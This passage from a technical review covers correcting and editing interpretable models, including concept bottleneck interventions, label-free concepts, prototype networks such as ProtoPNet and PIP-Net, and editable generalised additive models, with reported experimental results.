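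The 91.2% reflects a very low threshold, since an order counts as harmful if any state along the way is worse than no correction by more than 0.00000001. The harms are tiny differences in cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A harm of 0.0054 would lower the probability of the right species from 0.700 to about 0.696.

The benefits are just as small. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts would raise the same probability to only about 0.701. These hybrids hardly use their concepts, so edits may do little harm mostly because they have little effect, as Lai and colleagues warned.

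The labels may explain part of this. Verghese and colleagues corrected concepts with CUB's noisy per-image labels, so some corrections probably replaced correct values with wrong ones. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrids gained far more from corrections, but he used majority-voted labels, so each correction also revealed something about the species.

### Combinations the label predictor has never seen

Partial corrections can do harm even when the concept set is complete and the model has no side channel. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that birds with a black crown usually have a black throat and black underparts too. Suppose the encoder misses all three in a photograph of a crow, and a user corrects only the crown. The predicted concepts now describe a bird with a black crown and a pale body, which fits a tern better than a crow. The correction makes the concepts more accurate, but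 it may also make the label predictor more likely to choose the wrong species.

In other cases the edited list fits no species. An independently trained label predictor learns from at most 200 majority-voted lists, one for each species, while 112 yes-or-no concepts allow 2¹¹² possible lists. Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept was enough to increase the error on CUB by 25%.

L_mono deals with this by training the label predictor on partly corrected lists. Other researchers instead use each correction to update the concepts the user has not checked.

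### Letting one correction update the others

The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues predicts how the concepts vary together as well as a value for each one. It treats the concept logits as draws from a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of concepts is linked. When a user corrects the concepts in S, the model moves the others by the standard formula for conditioning such a distribution:

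```
new μ_rest = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ · (η′_S − μ_S)
```

η′_S holds the logits that represent the user's answers. With one correction and one linked concept, the formula multiplies the change in the first by their covariance and divides by the first one's variance.

Take a yellow warbler for which the encoder gives "mainly yellow" a logit of −1 and "yellow crown" a logit of −0.5. Let both variances be 1 and the covariance 0.8. The user marks the bird as mainly yellow. For a single correction, the model's rule moves the logit 2.58 standard deviations toward the user's answer, which is the edge of a 99% confidence region:

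```
mainly yellow:  −1.0 + 2.58       =  1.58
yellow crown:   −0.5 + 0.8 × 2.58 =  1.56
```

The edit also raises the crown's logit from −0.5 to 1.56, which raises its probability from 0.38 to 0.83, so one edit has corrected two concepts. The label predictor receives zeros and ones drawn from these probabilities, as in a hard CBM.

On CUB, the stochastic model was 69.9% accurate before any correction, compared with 67.7% for a hard CBM. Its accuracy also rose faster over the first few corrections than that of the other models tested, including a CEM without RandInt. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model, which also links concepts, caught up only when nearly all the concepts were correct, and it took about 15 times as long to run.

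The main drawback is the size of the covariance matrix, which grows with the square of the number of concepts. For 112 concepts, the network has to predict more than 6,000 numbers per photograph. A variant with one fixed matrix for the whole dataset avoids this and lets users see in advance which concepts are correlated, but it responded less well to corrections on photographs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* instead assigns each image probabilities over a limited number of hidden classes, within which the concepts are independent. Correcting a concept changes the class probabilities, which updates the remaining concepts without a matrix.

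Linked updates also weaken specificity, because an edit changes values that the user didn't touch. These extra changes help when the bird follows the usual pattern, but they introduce errors for exceptions such as a yellow bird with a black crown. A mistaken correction can also spread to the linked values. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for the user's uncertainty.

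#### Adding the links to a finished model

In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar effect without changing the original model. They trained a small extra network on simulated series of corrections. It takes a partly corrected list of concepts and predicts better values for the unchecked ones, leaving the user's entries unchanged. The table shows how many corrections a sequentially trained CBM needed to reach the same result. On the birds, each correction covers a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours.

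| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: 93.9% of species right | about 24 | about 16 |
| Birds: concept loss down to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| Animals: 98% of species right | 19 | 12 |
| Animals: concept loss down to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |

The concepts improved much more than the final answers, perhaps because many of the repaired concepts were not needed to identify the animal. On celebrity faces the gain was small, and accuracy stayed below 38% even with every concept correct, because the eight noisy concepts contain too little information about the label.

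On the bird data, the choice of training method mattered more than realignment. The sequential model's accuracy, averaged over the whole series of corrections, was about 88% without realignment and 90% with it. An independently trained model averaged about 95% without realignment and slightly more with it. Designers who expect users to make many corrections should therefore probably consider independent training first.

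The extra network also adapts to the order of corrections it saw in training, but real users will follow their own order. When Singhi and colleagues trained it on corrections that began with the most uncertain concepts and tested it on corrections made in random order, it did worse than a network trained on random order.

#### Updating the side channel as well

In the severity-score example, the harm arose because z kept its old value while the concept changed. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) describes a stochastic CBM whose normal distribution covers both the named concepts and the unnamed activations in a side channel, so a correction can update the side channel through the same formula. The model predicts a separate covariance matrix for each input, so it could in principle learn that z should flip when a user flips "swelling".

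The researchers tested it on the reduced concept sets, with 22 concepts for the birds and 9 for the animals. These are the accuracies before any correction:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

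With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the residual model scored above 90%. The linear classifier scored lower with the same true concepts, so the side channel was still contributing. The residual model also did better than the CEM when only a few concepts were corrected, but not when all of them were.

It is less clear how much of this comes from updating the side channel, because the researchers trained the model with a version of L_int, and this loss made a large difference. Without it, corrections to the model with 500 unnamed activations left accuracy almost unchanged, even though the side channel was part of the same distribution. With it, the model responded strongly to corrections at either size. The researchers also warn that the learned links between concepts and side channel may be weak, in which case a correction would hardly move the side channel.

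Linking the concepts didn't always improve the concept predictions either. On the animal data, their average quality fell slightly after the first corrections and recovered only as more were made. The ordinary stochastic CBM showed a similar dip with the full set of 85 concepts.

### Which concepts to correct first

If a person will check only a few concepts, a model can suggest which ones. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for this. The simplest useful rule picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another picks the concept whose true value would be expected to change the prediction most:

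```
expected change = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 1, ŷ)
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The rule evaluates both possible answers and weights each by the probability the encoder assigns to it.

On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. The difference was smaller when each correction covered a whole group of concepts, at 11 groups in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first. On the skin-disease photographs, the expected-change rule did best, but its advantage over random order was also smaller. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images worked better than giving each image the same number, because hard cases could then receive more.

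Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined these ideas and added the cost of asking:

```
score = α · uncertainty + β · influence on the prediction − γ · cost
```

For chest X-rays, they gave each finding a cost of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how hard it is to identify. A non-expert can spot a fracture or a support device, while other findings need a radiologist. The abstract reports gains of 5 to 10% over competing methods after five questions, on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. An idealised policy that used the right answers to choose its questions did noticeably better, so the rule could be improved.

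These results depend on a program that can always look up the answer in the majority-voted labels. In one of their bird examples, the policy selects questions about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are closed. The questions are sensible for a model that can't detect these parts, but a person looking at the same photograph can't see them either. That person could answer only by recognising the species, and then wouldn't need the model. Chauhan and colleagues state that they ran no experiments with people, and the advantage of uncertainty-based rules on CUB may well shrink when people supply the answers.

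### When the person is unsure or wrong

People also make mistakes, and when the encoder is accurate, their corrections can add more errors than they remove. Koh and colleagues' bird models predicted about 97% of concepts correctly. Suppose a person who is right 90% of the time re-enters 100 randomly chosen values. They will fix about 2.7 of the encoder's 3 mistakes but introduce about 9.7 new ones. The same person would help if they re-entered only the values where the encoder is close to guessing, provided they can make out details that the encoder misses.

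Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied users who are unsure. They first used chest X-rays and images of handwritten digits to simulate users who entered a probability instead of a definite yes or no. Models trained on definite labels gained much less from such corrections, even when uncertainty was low. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training made things worse.

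CUB's original annotators could mark their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The researchers had to turn these marks into probabilities, and the effect of the corrections changed a good deal with the probability they assigned to "probably". It also depended on how they divided the remaining probability among the other answers. Someone who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or merely pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded, and a single confidence mark doesn't record which shapes they have ruled out.

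They then collected more detailed answers from 89 people. Each described two bird photographs by dragging bars to show how likely each option was in all 28 concept groups, which gave 4,984 answers. Most people's probabilities were reasonable, but a few were far off. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, apparently because they rounded to 0 or 100.

When Collins and colleagues fed these answers into concept embedding models, some answers corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a right one wrong. Some still lowered accuracy even when the researchers used the right species to choose the order of the answers. Training on uncertain labels again helped only in part. The test was harder than normal use because the models had consistently got about half of the photographs wrong. The participants also never saw the model's predictions or the effect of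 their answers, so this was not a live study.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that learn to hand a concept to an expert, who may be inaccurate, only when the expert is more likely to be right than the encoder. This requires a good estimate of how reliable the expert is on each concept. Collins and colleagues found wide differences between people, which suggests that an estimate from one group of users may not suit the next person.

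Live studies, unlike recorded answers, show what people choose to edit and whether they follow the model afterwards. Bogani and colleagues found that people in the email study edited mainly the concepts that the model had got wrong, as designers hope they will. But just seeing the concepts also helped people with the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw the concepts but could not edit them were right 68% of the time. The researchers limited the model to six concepts to keep the task manageable, so nobody had to search through a hundred.

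*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* compared experts with lay people. Experts who could not edit agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. After edits, agreement rose by almost 13%, and the experts who made edits were also more accurate than those who could not. Lay people overtrusted the model in some groups but not all. Editing increased agreement in every group, but it also improved accuracy for those working with a less accurate model. The paper suggests that people who are unsure may simply follow the model.

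## Concepts named by another model instead of by people

To train an ordinary CBM, someone has to label every concept in every training image. For the full CUB dataset, that meant about 3.7 million judgements. Crowd workers can recognise a striped wing, but specialists have to label X-rays and skin lesions. Most datasets have no concept labels, so many designers now use other models to supply the concepts, the labels or both.

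### Concept directions in a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a network that someone has already trained. Just before its last layer, the network represents each image x as a list of numbers called an embedding, f(x). To find "stripes", the researchers take 50 images with stripes and 50 without, possibly from a different dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups of embeddings. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, cᵢ, becomes the concept. An image's score measures how far its embedding extends in that direction:

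```
scoreᵢ = f(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖²
```

A linear model then learns to predict the class from these scores. On CUB, an ordinary CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to do about as well.

CLIP can supply the direction when there are no example images. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The text embedding of "stripes" can therefore serve as cᵢ.

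A post-hoc model with only eight concepts separated benign from malignant skin lesions almost as well as the original network (an AUC of 0.947 against 0.963). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday photographs, the post-hoc approach reached 52% accuracy, compared with 70% for the original network. A hybrid version closed most of that gap, reaching 68%, by adding a side channel, a second predictor that reads the embedding directly.

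Interventions are harder to define than in an ordinary CBM. If cᵢ = (3, 4) and f(x) = (2, 1), the score is 10/25 = 0.4, but no particular score means "striped", so even a user who is certain about the stripes has no true value to enter. They could use a typical score from striped images, much like the percentile rule for logits, but that again requires labelled examples. Directions can also overlap. Changing the image to raise the "stripes" score would probably raise the "zebra pattern" score too, but editing the "stripes" score directly leaves the other unchanged.

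### A language model lists the concepts

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also automated the choice of concepts. They asked the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name or to each other, or apparently absent from the training images.

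CLIP scored every training image against every remaining phrase. The researchers trained a linear layer on top of the original network to produce scores that rise and fall with CLIP's, and dropped concepts whose CLIP scores this layer could not match well. They then trained a linear label predictor with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Their ImageNet model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network.

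Each concept's scores were rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one example of an intervention, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because the concept "a hat" scored 2.70. Setting this score to 0 produced the right answer.

On this scale, however, 0 means "as hat-like as the average training image", not "no hat". Setting the concept to 0 removes its contribution to every class, which is a reasonable way to stop a false detection from affecting the prediction. A user would need a negative number to indicate that a hat is definitely absent and a positive number to add a hat that the model missed, but the method doesn't supply either number. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that label-free concepts are never yes-or-no labels, so researchers have to define an intervention as replacing an activation.

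*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a caption as the bottleneck. A text classifier predicts the class from the caption, and a user intervenes by adding words instead of choosing a number. The researchers took test images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added one phrase to each caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs, and by about 13 points on CIFAR-100. But the added phrase was always the top-ranked concept of the correct class, whether or not the photograph showed it. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier responds to a hint about the answer, which is easier than responding correctly to an observation about the image.

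### Features first, names afterwards

A language model that lists concepts without access to the images may include some that the images can't show. Label-free concept sets have included "loud music", and one for skin lesions included "warm to the touch". Other researchers therefore look for features that a network already uses and name them later.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, names each feature with the closest word in a large vocabulary, and uses the features as the concept layer. Feature activations are zero or positive with no upper limit, so a user can switch a feature off but has no standard value for "on". The closest word can also be a poor name. For one photograph of a melanoma, the two features that contributed most were called "magnesium" and "ted". *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead has a multimodal language model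 summarise what each feature's highest-scoring images share.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat a name given by another model only as a hypothesis. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network they want to explain. GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept for whether the named property is present. They train a new concept layer on these labels, so the final model does not use the autoencoder's own features. Annotating 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost about $370.

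The resulting models were 73.7% accurate on birds and 72.2% on ImageNet, within about four points of the original networks, while using about five concepts per class to explain a prediction. GPT-4.1's answers give each concept a yes-or-no meaning that post-hoc and label-free scores lack. But the label predictor takes rescaled logits as input, so a user still has to choose a number to change a concept. In the published example, the model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a skin lesion and classified it as a basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

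### Random words in place of concepts

Before 2024, researchers had already noticed that randomly chosen words could give nearly the same accuracy as carefully chosen concepts if there were enough of them. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved why. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the original network's score for a class is 3z₁ + z₂. Replace the concepts with two meaningless mixtures:

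```
"pizza"  = z₁ + z₂
"ladder" = z₁ − z₂

2 × "pizza" + 1 × "ladder" = 3z₁ + z₂
```

The label predictor has recovered the original score exactly. In general, if the embedding has d numbers and the concept layer has k random mixtures of them, a linear label predictor can reproduce any linear classifier on the embedding once k reaches d. When k is less than d, the upper bound on the average squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it shrinks as k grows. A label-free model for ImageNet has thousands of concepts and an embedding of 2,048 numbers, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that the names are right.

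Srivastava and colleagues therefore limit the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. They also introduce a model, VLG-CBM, that uses an object detector to look for each proposed concept in the training images and discards concepts the detector never finds. The table compares the models' accuracy when each class uses five concepts on average. The "random" model has an untrained concept layer.

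| Dataset and original network | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, network trained on the same species | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first four rows, random layers fall well behind, so the limit works as intended. In the last row, a random layer beats the label-free CBM by 15 points. The network in that row had already learned to separate the 200 species, which is probably why even a few random mixtures of its features are enough to identify most birds.

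A short list of reasons can also mislead if the model uses others that aren't on the list. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class, 49% of the label-free CBM's bird predictions changed. The same cut changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but they had trained that model with the limit in place.

VLG-CBM has another leak because its detector, to save work, looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. A concept proposed for a single species can be labelled "present" only in photographs of that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species. De Santis and colleagues replaced all the concept names with phrases such as "bird pizza" but kept the class assignments. The resulting model nearly matched the original network while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

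When they had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell sharply for both real and random names, and real names did slightly better when explanations were short. De Santis and colleagues' own model was more accurate than its random-word version with three to five concepts per prediction, but about equally accurate with ten or more. They acknowledge that random words still do far better than chance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but had 92% leakage on celebrity faces.

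Later designs restrict how the label predictor can combine concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the decisions in a hierarchy and gives each decision its own concepts. With random concepts, it reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than a flat CBM but far above the 10% expected from guessing. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) removes concept scores that only repeat information from other scores, and points out that leakage is much harder to reduce when nobody knows the true concept values.

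Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), some of whom built the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, accept in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that a linear label predictor can get around the meaning of the concepts, so they remove it. One concept layer scores the image, and a second scores the text of each class name on the same concepts. The model multiplies the two sets of scores and adds up the largest products. With five concepts, it averaged 71.1% accuracy over four datasets, 2.5 points more than VLG-CBM. Because the class scores now have to come from text, the model can't simply fit a separate set of weights to random mixtures. But training also rewards the two layers for classifying images correctly, so they could still learn to share information that the concept names don't describe.

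### Changing a concept for every image

Correcting a concept score fixes one image. If the model relies on the wrong concept, the same mistake will return with the next image, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also edit the label predictor's weights. In a linear predictor, the two kinds of edit change a class's score as follows:

```
local edit:   wᵢ × (new scoreᵢ − old scoreᵢ)      this image only
global edit:  (new wᵢ − old wᵢ) × scoreᵢ          every image
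```

They tested global edits on models whose training photographs paired a class with a misleading object. For example, every keyboard in the training images appeared with a cat, but the test images showed keyboards without cats. In each of nine such cases, thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They did not see how their choices affected accuracy. On average they removed 3.65 concepts per case in 34 seconds.

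| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Remove the same number at random | 60.4% |
| Remove the volunteers' choices | 71.9% |
| Remove the best choices according to test data | 74.0% |
| Retrain on examples from the test conditions | 82.4% |

Every volunteer improved the average accuracy, but only eight improved it in all nine cases. People who knew only the names chose much better than chance, which is good evidence that the names matter. The evidence for specificity is weaker because the table covers only the class they were trying to fix.

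Side channels can limit global edits. In a separate test where the researchers knew which concept was misleading, removing it and rescaling the remaining weights raised accuracy by 9.3 points in the plain model but only 5.8 in the hybrid, whose second predictor could still use information about the removed concept. In the volunteers' study, however, the hybrid gained nearly as much as the plain model.

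Oikarinen and colleagues measured how edits meant to fix one prediction affected others. To make their ImageNet model score "grasshopper" above "cricket" for one photograph, they raised the weight from "a green color" to "grasshopper" and lowered the one to "cricket". Five such edits corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. The researchers選 chose these edits because they helped, so a typical edit would probably do worse.

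Because concept scores are rescaled and can be negative, lowering a concept's weight can raise the class score for some images. Suppose a user lowers the weight from "a green color" to "cricket" by 0.3. A photograph with a greenness score of 2 loses 0.6 from its cricket score, as intended, but one with a score of −1 gains 0.3 because its lack of green now counts less against it. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking every edit on validation data because the effects on other predictions are hard to foresee. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) uses a large vision-language model to guide such weight corrections.

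### Removing concepts and retraining

Removing a misleading concept can leave a model with too little information, or other concepts may still carry the misleading information. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) found both problems. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land. Six users removed the concepts they thought irrelevant from post-hoc CBMs, and the researchers measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The researchers ran the same kind of test on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading correlations.

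| Post-hoc CBM | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts without retraining made these models worse, although it had helped in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that their lists of 10 to 30 concepts were too short, which led the model to rely on the background and neglect useful bird features. After ordinary retraining, the model used the background again through other concepts. For example, once users had removed concepts such as "forest", the label predictor began to use "bamboo" for land birds.

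Their method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to correct the training data. It first records each training image's scores for those concepts. A small classifier then compares real pairs of background scores and bird labels with pairs with shuffled labels, and estimates the probability η that a pair came from the shuffled set. Each image gets a weight of η/(1 − η). A water bird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A water bird in a forest might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. CBDebug also blends pictures of unwanted concepts into some of the low-weight images, and retrains the label predictor on the result.

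The gains are large but uncertain. The worst-group result on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without blending did slightly better, at 55.6%. On celebrity faces, when a language model chose the concepts to remove, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Enouen and Galhotra warn that the method depends on good feedback and can't handle a concept that is misleading for one class but useful for another.

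*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to delete concepts that takes less computation than retraining, by approximating the model that retraining would produce. On CUB, the method identified nine of the ten concepts that mattered most in the retrained model. But if the retrained model would rely on a new shortcut, a good approximation of it probably will too.

### Whether the edits are correct and specific

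These models only partly meet the correctness requirement. The volunteers' global edits usually helped, but the evidence for corrections to single images is mainly selected examples, such as the hat and the skin lesion. Without true concept values, researchers can't run the usual test of correcting concepts one by one across a whole dataset.

Labels from a stronger model are only a partial substitute for human labels. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with the human labels on CUB and found 69% agreement when the model received 25 images at once and 74% when it received one at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels. Still, a person who corrects "rufous crown" may mean something different from what the concept layer learned.

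Accuracy may not reveal that a model's concepts are poor. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, the average AUC for predicting the bird concepts fell from 90% to 74%, yet species accuracy with short explanations fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. Poorer concepts reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, from 72.2% to 56.8%. The researchers suggest that the bird task may be more prone to leakage because separating its classes takes less information.

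Specificity is even harder to achieve, because long lists contain many related concepts, and random-word models show that a label predictor can spread information about a class across scores whose names have nothing to do with it. Silencing one score may then leave most of the information the user wanted to remove, while removing some that they wanted to keep. Limiting the number of concepts reduces this risk, but De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no systematic way to check whether a concept layer has learned the concepts its scores are named after. They expect better multimodal models to improve the labels.

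Espinosa Zarlenga doubts that automatic naming can solve the problem in specialised fields, because it needs concepts that people can put into words and a model that can already recognise them. Oikarinen and colleagues largely agree, and recommend methods that use human labels when a medical dataset has them. A small number of human labels may help. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) adds human concept labels for 340 randomly chosen images to those from a vision-language model, and reports better accuracy and calibration than with the model's labels alone.

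## Editing prototypes, additive terms and word senses

To correct a concept, a user has to write in its true value, and many automatically named concepts have no such value. Some interpretable designs avoid this problem by making the output a plain sum of parts that a person can inspect. The user only has to decide whether a part should count for more, for less or for nothing:

```
score = part₁ + part₂ + … + partₙ

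multiply part i by m:   change in score = (m − 1) × partᵢ
```

Suppose a model scores a photograph 7 for "gull" and 6.5 for "tern". The gull score is the sum of 4 for the wing, 2 for the beak and 1 for a patch of sea, and the sea adds nothing to the tern score. A user who thinks the sea is irrelevant can set its contribution to zero, and can work out beforehand that the model will then choose "tern" by 6.5 to 6.

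The sum guarantees this direct effect as long as the edit leaves the other parts unchanged. The label "sea" may still be wrong, as with any causally faithful explanation. The guarantee ends if someone retrains the model. In a language model, it covers only the next word, because changing that word changes the input for everything that follows.

### Removing an image patch

In *ProtoPNet*, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, the parts are similarities to *prototypes*, which are patches from the training images. The network turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region, and compares every region q with every prototype p:

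```
similarity(p, q)  = log( (‖p − q‖² + 1) / (‖p − q‖² + ε) )
aⱼ(x)             = highest similarity of prototype j to any region of x
score for class y = Σⱼ wⱼʸ · aⱼ(x)
```

With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match gives a similarity of 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. Training needs only class labels, not annotations of parts such as wings or beaks. It also replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same class, so the display can show that patch beside the one it matches in the image being classified.

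ProtoPNet usually has ten prototypes per class, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, describe a design that needs far fewer and lets classes share them. Its formula is a scoring sheet:

```
score for class k = Σ_d p_d · ω_dk        with every ω_dk ≥ 0
```

Here p_d is between 0 and 1 and indicates how clearly prototype d is present. No weight is negative, so disabling a prototype can lower a class's score but never raise it.

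In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied the design to X-rays and images of skin lesions. Their hip-fracture model was 94.0% accurate with 99 prototypes, about seven of which appeared in an average image. In their ankle model, plaster casts and splints activated a prototype that served as evidence of a fracture. Those X-rays came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the data. In the skin images, about half of the benign lesions had a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did, so a classifier could learn to use the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. The researchers showed that people can correct such a model by disabling the unwanted prototypes.

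#### Forbidding a prototype

Disabling a prototype works on a finished model, but further training may produce the same prototype again. *ProtoPDebug*, from Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, therefore keeps a list of forbidden patches. A user looks at the training images that activate each prototype most and marks the ones where it responds to something irrelevant. The program cuts out that region, adds it to the list and retrains the model with an extra loss:

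```
forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest similarity between
                  any prototype of the class and any patch forbidden for it
```

A second loss rewards prototypes for staying close to patches that the user has approved.

To test ProtoPDebug, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three bird species, but not to the test photographs. With one marked example of each square, it did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. A rival method did worse, even when it received a mask of the irrelevant pixels for every training image.

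The average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on five bird species whose natural backgrounds had misled the model, though one species got slightly worse. These were the most confounded species the researchers could find, so a typical gain would probably be smaller. The prototypes focused much better on the birds, and a measure of this focus rose from 0.68 to 0.88. F1 for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large gain but still a poor score for a diagnostic test.

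The corrections took several rounds because new shortcuts appeared. After the user forbade the tree branches behind one species, the retrained model used a chain instead. The forgetting loss blocks only patches that resemble those the user has already forbidden, so the user has to keep checking until no bad prototypes remain.

#### When similar patches don't look similar

All of this assumes that a person can tell from the patches what a prototype detects. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found two ways this assumption fails. First, they altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the photographed bird's stomach with very high similarity, although the model still named the right species. In a test on 200 photographs, they could move the match for at least one of the five strongest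 prototypes in 99.5% of cases with one network and 93% with another. Training against such noise cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Their second test used ordinary JPEG compression instead of noise designed to fool the model. They heavily compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen when images come from different sources. One model was 80.2% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 44.8% on the originals. The photographs' similarities to the model's prototypes also fell sharply, although the two versions of each photograph look much alike.

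This matters for editing because the display showed parts of birds, while the model was relying partly on traces of compression. A user who wanted to remove the effect of compression would have found no prototype for it, and removing a "wing" prototype would have removed some of the model's response to wings along with some of its response to compression. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, it decides from prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The compression test undermines only the third. Adding randomly compressed images to the training data largely closed the accuracy gap (74.7% against 76.3%) and made the similarities more stable, but a designer can use this remedy only if they know about the problem.

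A single prototype can also stand for two things. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, children in drawings are happy if the drawing includes a sun or a dog. Earlier designs pull images of the same class toward the same prototypes, so they may learn one prototype for both sun and dog. Disabling "sun" would then also disable "dog". PIP-Net is designed to prevent this by first learning prototypes without class labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example with different colours, and trains the network to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both. This helps, but *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net's users still frequently encounter prototypes with no clear meaning.

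### Redrawing a curve

With a table of patient records, the parts can be much clearer, because the inputs already have names. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

```
score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)
```

If x₁ is age, a doctor can plot f₁ and see how much each age adds to the predicted risk. Many versions also include terms for pairs of inputs, which appear as heat maps.

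Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case for editing such a model in 2015. Their model predicted pneumonia patients' risk of dying, and it gave those with asthma a lower risk than the others. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively, often in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Because asthma had its own term in the model, doctors could see the problem and change the term.

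*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes an editor for such curves that Caruana later worked on. In its example, a doctor replaces an irregular stretch of the pneumonia curve with a gradual rise in risk from age 81 to 87. One panel of the editor shows how the edit changes the model's performance, another shows which patients it affects, and a third records each edit and the reason for it, so that a colleague can undo the change.

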